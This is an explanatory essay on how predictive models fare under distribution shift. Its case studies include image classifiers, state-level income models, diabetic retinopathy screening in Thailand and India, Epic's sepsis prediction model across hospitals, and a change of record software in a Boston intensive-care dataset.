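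The argument assumes that each group's own distribution of inputs and outcomes is the same in both places, and only the groups' proportions differ. That is a strong assumption for a model that moves to a new region, because Liu and colleagues often found that the relation between inputs and outcomes changed from place to place. Fairness constraints can also bring real gains in accuracy. As Asiaee and Aryan acknowledge, Blum and Stangl showed in 2020 that if a disadvantaged group's labels are noisier, or its positive cases are under-represented, a fairness constraint can recover the most accurate model possible. Either explanation could account for a surprising gain in accuracy, so a developer who sees one has to find out whether the group's labels or its share of the data is wrong.

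## Models used on people and places missing from the training data

The country shares reported for ImageNet, such as 45% from the United States, are based only on photographs that researchers could locate. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, inferred each photograph's country from clues such as its web address and the text around it. This worked for about 2 million of the 9 million photographs in Open Images, a second public collection, and for a smaller share of ImageNet. In Open Images, 32% of the located photographs came from the United States. Only 1% came from China and 2% from India, about the same as those countries' shares in ImageNet. The located photographs may not be typical of the rest, but the skew is so large in both collections that it is probably real.

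To find out whether the skew mattered, the team tested two published classifiers of the same design, one trained on each collection. They asked crowdworkers in Hyderabad to find web pictures that matched certain labels and came from a community the workers identified with. Both classifiers were far less likely to recognise the Hyderabad bridegrooms than the bridegrooms in the standard test images. The ImageNet classifier often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour. When the team mapped which pixels had most influenced these predictions, the map highlighted the face in every case they checked, although the clothes might seem the likelier cause of the error.

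In a second test, they used web pictures they could trace to particular countries. The Open Images classifier recognised bridegrooms from the United States and Australia more consistently than those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. (Suresh and Guttag attribute the Pakistan result to an ImageNet classifier, but the published plot is for Open Images.) For some other labels, the classifier did about equally well everywhere.

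This study is well known, but its evidence is thin. Shankar and colleagues plotted the probabilities that the classifiers assigned but reported no error rates, so readers can't tell how many more bridegrooms a classifier misses in Pakistan. The crowdworkers used web search, and the team filtered the located pictures with another classifier. The test may therefore have left out pictures that no classifier recognises, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The team also didn't retrain a classifier on more Indian weddings to see whether the gap closed.

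They don't name a kind of shift, but covariate shift fits best, because the correct label for a photograph of a bridegroom in Hyderabad is "bridegroom" no matter who labels it, and the training data has few pictures like it. If so, adding more such pictures should help.

Face analysis provides some evidence that models perform worse on people who are poorly represented in their training data. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of commercial systems that classify faces by gender, found significantly worse performance on dark-skinned women. IBM then collected a more diverse set of images, retrained its system, and reported a tenfold fall in the error rate for that group. But the same repair doesn't work on every kind of data.

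### Income models that cross state lines

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) argues that with enough data, an image classifier's errors can approach zero for every group, because a clear photograph contains everything needed to say what it shows. This isn't true of models that predict from tables of records. A person's age, schooling and occupation don't determine their income, so even the best possible model will be wrong about some people however much data it has, and the developer can only influence which people those are.

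More than 300 papers on fairness have used Adult, a table of 48,842 people from a 1994 US survey. The task is to predict who earns over $50,000. In 1994 that was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model can therefore be accurate for these two groups by nearly always predicting "no". A standard regression is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. A different income threshold changes both the gaps between groups and how well fairness methods reduce them. Testing a method only on Adult shows how it behaves at one unusual threshold in one year.

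Ding and colleagues built replacement datasets from the American Community Survey, a compulsory census survey sent to about 3.5 million households a year. The 2018 data for the income task cover 1.6 million people. A model fitted to their reconstruction of the 1994 data correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black ones, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. A model fitted to the 2018 data, with over thirty times as many people, had a gap of 14.8 points. The two results aren't fully comparable because both models used a $50,000 threshold. About 24% of people earned more than that in 1994, against 37% of the people in the 2018 data, so the two prediction tasks differed somewhat. Still, the larger sample did not eliminate the gap.

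The researchers also used the new data to fit an income model to one state at a time, then test it on that state and the 49 others. Accuracy changed a lot from state to state, and so did the difference between racial groups in how often the model predicted a high income. Both could go up or down. When the researchers adjusted a model to equalise predictions between groups in the state it was fitted to, its predictions could still be unequal in other states.

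Ding and colleagues don't split these changes into kinds of shift. Liu and colleagues later studied transfers between states that greatly reduced accuracy, and usually found that the relation between inputs and outcome had changed. Using an American income model in another state is therefore a harder problem than classifying images of an unfamiliar wedding, because extra records from the old state are little help in learning the new relation.

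Models transferred better to later years than to other places. A model fitted to national data from 2014 lost a little accuracy each year to 2018, while its racial gap stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness adjustment. However, four fairly uneventful years are a weak test of how well models hold up over time.

Fitting one model to the whole country gave lower accuracy (81.7%) than fitting a separate model in each state and pooling the results (82.8%), even though each state model had far fewer records to learn from. The racial gap was also slightly smaller with separate models, at 16.9 points instead of 17.7. Even when a national dataset covers every state, a single model fitted to it has to compromise between states where the same facts imply different incomes.

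### Google's eye-screening model in Thai clinics

The most detailed observations of a model used in a new place come from medical screening. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it isn't caught in time. Screening involves photographing the back of the eye and having a trained person check the image for damage. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, of whom 200 specialise in the retina, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). Half of them practise in Bangkok. Nurses outside Bangkok sent photographs away for grading, and the results could take ten weeks.

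A Google model could give a result in under ten minutes. On stored photographs from Thailand's screening programme, it found 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the human graders. But that test used only photographs that were good enough to grade.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses used the model on patients. Over eight months, they visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, observed eye screenings and interviewed the nurses. They describe a tension between the image quality the model required and the quality a clinic with few resources could deliver.

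MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) describes nurses who photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain standard, and it rejected more than a fifth of them. Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard on people without a car or paid leave. Some nurses thought the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and they lost time retaking or editing them. The model ran on remote servers, so the clinic also had to upload each image over its internet connection. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

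This was covariate shift towards blurred and dark images, which were rare in the training data. The quality check stopped the model from guessing at images it couldn't read and getting some of them wrong, but it meant travel and lost wages for patients. Sensitivity calculated on gradable photographs doesn't reflect either kind of harm.

In response, the team changed the procedure but not the model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began reviewing rejected images alongside the patient's records. Previously, every patient with a rejected image was automatically referred. The change spared some people an unnecessary trip.

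The model was accurate on the photographs it accepted. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the retina specialists who checked its work found 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both. The study left out people whose eyes staff couldn't photograph, and Google helped to fund it. Even so, it seems clear that Thai patients' retinas were not the main difficulty.

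### Good and bad transfers in India

The largest deployment is in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where Aravind Eye Hospitals has screened more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy with Google's model. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the model using random samples drawn about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023. Three American ophthalmologists graded every photograph, one from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites.

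Among gradable photographs, the model identified 97.0% of severe and proliferative cases, the two most advanced stages, with a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four advanced cases one stage too low, but that stage also leads to a referral, so no patient with advanced disease would have gone without one. Because only 3.7% of patients had advanced disease, about half of those the model classified as advanced did not have it.

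The model still judged 20.9% of the photographs ungradable, close to the share in Thailand, while the ophthalmologists judged only 13.1% ungradable. In people over 60, the model rejected about a third. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers had set the quality check to protect accuracy, and that a hospital could loosen it. Patients didn't always need another trip after a rejection, since staff could take more photographs and use eye drops to widen the pupil.

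The study probably makes the model look better than it is. The researchers dropped images on which the three ophthalmologists couldn't agree, which are likely to be the hard ones, and several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily. But the team deserves credit for publishing, because they know of no other large study of an approved eye-screening product after its launch.

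A different product did much worse in the same country. The Singapore Eye Research Institute developed the model on photographs taken through dilated pupils, but Zeiss sold it for use with a handheld camera and undilated pupils. Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, tested it on 11,199 people in 20 parts of India. Field workers with little training took the pictures in people's homes.

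The model identified only 62.7% of the eyes that human graders had labelled referable, and only 29.6% of the eyes it labelled referable were correct. Some of the missed eyes would still have led to a hospital referral because the model labelled them ungradable. Counting ungradable eyes as referrals, it found 72.1% of the eyes that needed one. The field workers were using the product for its stated purpose, grading undilated photographs from this camera, but the training data didn't match that purpose.

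Nunez do Rio and colleagues call this a worst case, with some reason. The human graders saw every photograph of each eye, while the model saw only those centred on the macula, the middle of the retina. The graders also disagreed with each other fairly often about which eyes needed a hospital visit. Results varied widely between sites, and at two of the 20, the model found over 90% of the eyes that needed a visit.

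Good photographs may not be enough to make automated screening for diabetic retinopathy accurate. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial systems on 250 people with diabetes in and around Chandigarh, in northern India. Trained optometrists took the photographs. At the rural health centre, where most of the participants came from, patients first sat in a darkened room for at least two minutes to widen their pupils. Human graders could read 97% of the eyes, yet the systems' sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80%, and their specificity from 14% to 96%. One system classified 89% of eyes as having retinopathy, while the graders found it in 27%.

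The company behind the best system spent four months changing it, and the team then used it on another 343 patients at a health centre in Punjab. The published sensitivity for detecting any retinopathy is 99.6%, which can't be correct. The system flagged 124 eyes and the graders found disease in 189, so it detected at most 66% of the diseased eyes. The figures make sense if someone swapped the labels for sensitivity and specificity, which would make the true sensitivity about 65%. Sensitivity for disease serious enough to need a referral was 79%.

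This system had the opposite problem from Google's in that it rejected too few eyes. The graders considered 50 eyes unreadable, 21 of which had cataracts, but the system rejected only about four of them and graded nearly all the rest. Referral was also an unreliable safeguard. The team reached 28 of the 64 referred patients by telephone, and only nine of those had seen an eye doctor. Many of the others were busy with the harvest.

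### What distinguished the models that transferred well

The table below compares these tests. The first two rows are earlier tests of Google's model that Brant and colleagues list for comparison.

| Place and system | Photographs | What counted as a case | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, Google | Stored | Referable disease | 87.0% or 96.1%, depending on the threshold | 98.5% or 93.9% |
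| Thailand, Google | Stored | Moderate disease or worse | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Thailand, Google | Nurses in nine primary care sites | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Tamil Nadu, Google | Staff at 45 clinics and hospitals | Severe or proliferative disease | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| 20 parts of India, Zeiss | Field workers with handheld cameras | Referable disease or an ungradable eye | 72.1% | 85.7% |
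| Chandigarh area, three companies | Trained optometrists | Any retinopathy | 60–80% | 14–96% |

The country explains very little of this. Google's model did well in France, Thailand and southern India, and the Zeiss product did badly on Indian patients whom Google's model might have served well. The training data look more important. Google trained its model on over 130,000 images from an American screening network together with three sets from Indian hospitals, so Tamil Nadu wasn't really missing from the training data. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* concludes that training data should reflect the patients and image quality that a model will handle in practice. Thailand is the better test of transfer to a new population, and the model passed it, at least on the photographs it accepted.

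The clinics also differed. Aravind had eye drops to dilate difficult pupils, and at many of its sites an ophthalmologist examined the patient or reviewed the case remotely. The Zeiss product had to work with whatever images a field worker could capture in someone's living room. In Punjab, agreement between the system and the graders on who had retinopathy rose from none in February to a good level in June, although nobody had retrained the system. Duggal and colleagues credit the optometrist, whose photographs improved with practice. The February figure may come from very few patients, but the explanation is plausible, and it means that a clinic can sometimes reduce a mismatch by changing the inputs.

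The bottom row also looks worse than it should because its definition of a case includes mild retinopathy. Mild retinopathy may show up as only a few tiny bulges in the blood vessels, which are much easier to miss than advanced disease. None of the rows for Google's model includes mild disease, so these studies don't show how the model would have done in Chandigarh.

Finally, products perform differently even on the same patients in the same place. Digital Health's *AI testing platform removes commercial bias for NHS use* (2025) describes a test in north-east London in which eight approved systems graded 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits. The patients were 32% white, 17% Black and 39% South Asian. The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation* reports that the systems' performance in detecting disease that might need treatment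 ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The organisers had invited 25 companies, and 17 didn't take part. In Chandigarh, a system with US regulatory approval dropped out after interim results showed poor specificity. Published comparisons therefore probably cover the better products on the market.

### When the user supplies the input

A chatbot's user supplies its input, as the nurse with the camera did. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on a February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*. Chatbots working alone identified the medical condition in a test case 95% of the time. Members of the public using the chatbots identified it less than 35% of the time, which was worse than with a Google search. Science News attributes the drop to how the volunteers wrote their prompts.

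This resembles the Thai clinics more than ImageNet. The illnesses were the same in both conditions, but the model received whatever a worried person thought to mention instead of a complete written case. A test that gives the model the written case directly leaves out the person's account, much as the early Thai test left out the photographs nobody could grade.

The chatbots in the February 2026 study are now out of date, so 35% is not an estimate for current models. But better medical knowledge alone would not have closed much of the gap, because the chatbots already got 95% of the cases right when they had all the facts. A newer model would have to improve mainly by asking users for the facts they left out.

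## One sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The eye-screening products differed in their training data, cameras and clinics, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. The Epic Sepsis Model allows a cleaner comparison because Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many US hospitals, supplied hundreds of them with the same formula for years. Several teams then checked how well that formula worked on their own patients.

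### What a sepsis alert is for

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. About one in three people who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But no single test confirms sepsis, and a patient who is developing it can look much like one who is ill for another reason.

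An alert is meant to make a nurse or doctor reassess a patient sooner. It is useful only if it is right often enough for staff to keep responding and arrives before they notice the problem themselves.

### Version 1 and the Michigan test

Epic built version 1 on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It is a penalised logistic regression:

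$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k.$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of sepsis, and the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. The penalty keeps the coefficients $\beta$ small so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns too closely. Epic then fixed the coefficients and gave every hospital the same ones. The software recalculated each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8.

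Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. An early outside test, by a team that included an Epic employee, came close to that range. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reported an AUC of 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But patients reached the model's alert threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had first drawn blood to measure lactate, a test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

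A University of Michigan study made the model notorious. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

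Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, all but 183 were already getting timely antibiotics. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up. Those 183 were 7% of all the patients with sepsis, not 7% of the patients whom doctors had missed, as some news reports stated.

Epic objected to the threshold. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, a spokesperson said that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses need a higher one. The company also said that hospitals must tune the model before using it, and that customers can see the whole formula. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a further argument that the model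 would probably have identified the 183 patients in real use.

The argument about thresholds answers only part of the criticism, because a higher threshold reduces false alarms but can't raise the AUC, and 0.63 is poor. EHRIntelligence describes a later evaluation in which higher thresholds made the model miss too many patients and delayed its alerts further. Epic's argument about the 183 patients is stronger, since some of them might have benefited from earlier treatment. Whether that justifies flagging 6,971 depends on how much work each check involves. Epic's customers had some warning about false alarms. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) cites an Epic report that gave a positive predictive value of only 16% at a threshold of 4.

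### The same formula at other hospitals

Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. Lyons and colleagues tested version 1 on about 807,000 admissions at nine hospitals in one network. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, based on figures obtained from Lyons and colleagues. The two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of admissions, had the lowest AUCs, 0.54 and 0.56. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

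A likely explanation for this is that in a hospital full of very sick people, many patients without sepsis also have abnormal vital signs and blood tests, so the formula is worse at separating them from patients who have it. The sepsis rate itself can't be the cause, because a pure prevalence shift leaves the AUC unchanged.

The model also performed poorly in emergency departments. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two public hospitals in Houston in 2023. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, they report a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. In half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The software displayed an alert only when someone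 opened the patient's chart, which may account for some of the delay.

Most of the Houston patients were Hispanic or Black, and many were poor. Ostermayer and colleagues think this population probably differed from Epic's training sample and that the difference affected the results. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the alert's accuracy between groups. They also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so we can't tell from their results whether the population or the definition was responsible.

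Across published tests, version 1's AUC ranges from 0.47 to 0.83, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, but it doesn't come from an unusually unsuitable hospital. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, got it at Michigan, from a set of 77,582 hospitalisations that also produced an AUC of 0.87:

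| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before staff first acted as if they suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had acted on a suspicion of sepsis before the patient met the formal criteria, meaning they had ordered at least one of antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture.

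Kamran and colleagues suspect *label leakage*, in which a model's inputs contain traces of the answer. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection, so the score can go up because of the doctor's suspicion. In stored records, this looks like early detection by the model.

Early predictions are also harder because there is less data. To see how much this mattered, the team fitted a simple model that used no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Version 1's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The difficulty of predicting sepsis early may therefore explain more than half of Version 1's drop, and Version 1's reliance on what doctors had done may explain the rest.

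### When COVID-19 arrived

In spring 2020, the patients in American hospitals changed within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares version 1's alerts in four health systems in the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned surgery. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

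Some of that increase came from healthier patients staying away. If the missing patients would never have triggered an alert, and nothing else had changed, the same 953 alerts would have covered 14% of the remaining patients. The share reached 21% because the model issued about 400 more alerts a day, presumably since COVID-19 causes many of the same abnormal readings as sepsis. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, with more variation among smaller ones.

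The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so the additional alerts may have been correct. But even a correct alert takes up a nurse's time, and hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures mainly for bacterial infections.

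Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as it ranked other patients, despite the large difference in alerts. If that holds generally, the ranking stayed about as accurate, but the old alert threshold was no longer suitable. Raising the threshold might then have worked as well as switching the alerts off, although in April 2020 hospitals had little data to choose a new one.

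### Version 2 and local training

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also changed the predicted outcome to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines a suspected infection with worsening organ function. Hospitals can now train the model on their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

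Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained version 2 locally before switching it on:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
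| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Version 2 clearly performed better than version 1, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 also depends less on doctors having already noticed sepsis. When the team counted only scores from before staff acted, version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

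The model still produced many false alerts, mainly because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth it raised no alert for 96% of the patients without sepsis, but the remaining 4% outnumbered the sepsis cases it caught by about four to one. Hospitals often mute further alerts for a few hours after the first. This reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate, and an early false alarm can block a later correct one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), a study with data from eight New York hospitals, shows that an algorithm with a higher AUC can do less good when staff have limited time to respond.

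It is unclear how much local training contributed to the improvement, because Epic changed the algorithm and the outcome at the same time, and Wong, Currey and colleagues had no copy without local training for comparison. Tuttle and colleagues tested the "global" version, which has no local training, at three hospitals in the Boston area. Its per-patient AUC was 0.86, within the range of the four locally trained sites. This suggests that the other changes account for much of the improvement.

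For individual predictions, the global version ranked patients much less accurately, with an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon at sites with locally trained versions. But Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. This is probably a harder test, because a model can't score higher just by predicting more risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common.

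Even with local training, version 2 did worse at the two academic centres with the most complicated patients, as Lyons and colleagues had found with version 1. It also can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis before having a blood count, so the AUCs in the table don't cover them. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases.

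The outcome a model is trained to predict may also come too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Training on local records with the same definition doesn't remove that gap.

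### How much was population mismatch?

Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. They tested the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition behind US hospital quality reports, and 0.85 for the one used in public health surveillance. Changing the definition moved the AUC by up to 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst sites in the four-system study.

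The choice of patients had a larger effect. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and sepsis is easy to rule out in most of those patients. Among people admitted through the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. A hospital that sees many minor cases will therefore tend to report a better AUC for the same model. This may have raised the AUC at MetroHealth, where the median stay was about five hours, compared with 30 hours in Oregon.

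| What varied | What stayed the same | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which scores counted (version 1) | Hospital, patients and formula | 0.47 to 0.87 |
| Which patients counted (version 2) | Health system, model and definition | 0.75 to 0.89 |
| Definition of sepsis (version 2) | Patients and scores | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Hospital (version 1, nine hospitals) | Formula and research team | 0.54 to 0.72 |

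This makes unfamiliar patients seem a less likely explanation for Michigan's AUC of 0.63. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote that study, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counted as sepsis and when it began. Epic had counted cases billed as sepsis and dated them from the moment a clinician intervened. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, this is mostly measurement bias, because Epic used bills and doctors' actions as stand-ins for the disease. The AUC of 0.87 supports this reading, because the formula ranked Michigan's patients better than Epic had promised once late scores counted.

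Population mismatch probably did play a part elsewhere. In Colorado, Bennett and colleagues also used billing codes, yet their AUC was below Epic's range. The model didn't run in those hospitals' emergency departments, which may have lowered the AUC. The nine-hospital study is stronger evidence, because one team compared the same formula across sites. Even there, a perfect model would not remove all the variation, because sepsis is harder to recognise in some hospitals' patients than in others'.

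### Epic's other tools

Epic sells several other predictive models, each of which it developed on data from a few hospitals. Patel and colleagues pooled the published external tests:

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled external AUC | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
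| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The deterioration model's AUC held up on average but ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across tests. Some of the other gaps are partly due to who was tested. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered people aged 65 or over and found 0.82. The sepsis figure draws on fewer independent sites than it seems to, because two of its three studies come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods.

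### Did the sepsis model harm anyone?

None of these validation studies measured whether the sepsis model harmed patients. Ostermayer and colleagues couldn't assess clinical outcomes, and Wong, Currey and colleagues didn't design their study to measure deaths. Kamran and colleagues note that false alarms could lead to unnecessary antibiotics or draw staff away from patients who need them. A missed case is harmful if staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance, but in Michigan staff usually began treatment without waiting for an alert.

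In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson defended the model in response to Kamran and colleagues, citing research in which it cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and got patients antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

The 44% comes from *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023), which compared deaths at one centre before and after it began using the score. Other changes at the centre could have contributed, and Cull and colleagues call their result hypothesis generating. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the timing of antibiotics.

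Sepsis alerts may do some good. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced an alert system. That average covers many systems, so it can't show that Epic's model saved lives. But even with an AUC of 0.63, Epic's model could still have helped some patients if an alert led someone to re-examine them.

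## When knowledge and practice change after training

Some organisations were still using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model ten years after the last of the records it was built on. Even where the patients hardly changed over that time, treatments, record systems and routines did. Friedman and Nissenbaum's "new societal knowledge" covers part of this problem. There are four main ways for a model to go out of date while its users stay the same people:

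| What changes | Case | Main kind of shift | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Kidney specialists replace a race-based formula | Concept | Sudden on paper, gradual in use |
| Definitions or codes | An intensive-care unit changes its record software | Covariate and concept | Sudden |
| Practice or equipment | Inputs to four hospital models arrive late or not at all | Covariate and concept | Gradual |
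| Behaviour | People change how they search for flu | Concept | Either |

None of these is mainly a prevalence shift. In a pure prevalence shift, a diagnosis becomes more or less common, but the people who have it look the same as before. A new definition can immediately make a diagnosis more common, but the patients it adds are often milder cases, so the diagnosed group looks different too.

New knowledge usually causes a concept shift. Suppose a model correctly estimates a patient's risk of death at 30%, and then doctors adopt a drug that prevents a third of such deaths. A patient with the same inputs now has a 20% risk. If the drug lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, the model still ranks patients correctly but overestimates every risk, and the error grows as more doctors prescribe the drug.

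A new guideline can suddenly change which answer is correct, even when patients' health has not changed. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney societies recommended replacing the standard formula for estimating kidney function, which gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result. Any model that reproduced the old formula became outdated.

### A new record system in a Boston hospital

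Many studies of medical prediction use MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Its curators shifted each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200 to protect privacy. Researchers can't tell which patients came first, so they train and test on a random mix of years.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the actual years of the records, 2001 to 2012. They used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die in the unit. In their main comparison, they retrained each model every year on all the earlier years and tested it on the next.

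In 2008 the hospital switched to new record software, which stored every measurement under a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from code 211 to code 220045. For a model trained on the old codes, those columns were now empty for every patient, and the new columns had been empty throughout its training data. The AUC of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, fell by up to 0.29 from its level in the first test year.

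The team then grouped the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical categories, so that both heart-rate codes filled the same column. This reduced the largest drop to 0.06. Three other types of model lost between 0.13 and 0.22 with the raw codes, and between 0.01 and 0.13 with the grouped categories.

This is an extreme covariate shift, because the new records look nothing like the training data. It is also a concept shift. Before 2008, an empty heart-rate column might have indicated something about a patient's care, but afterwards it only showed which software the hospital used.

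Even with annual retraining, most of the models that used raw codes recovered slowly, probably because records with the old codes still made up most of their training data. One model began to recover after about two years of new records. A hospital that retrains on its full history after a change like this may therefore get a model that mostly fits the old system.

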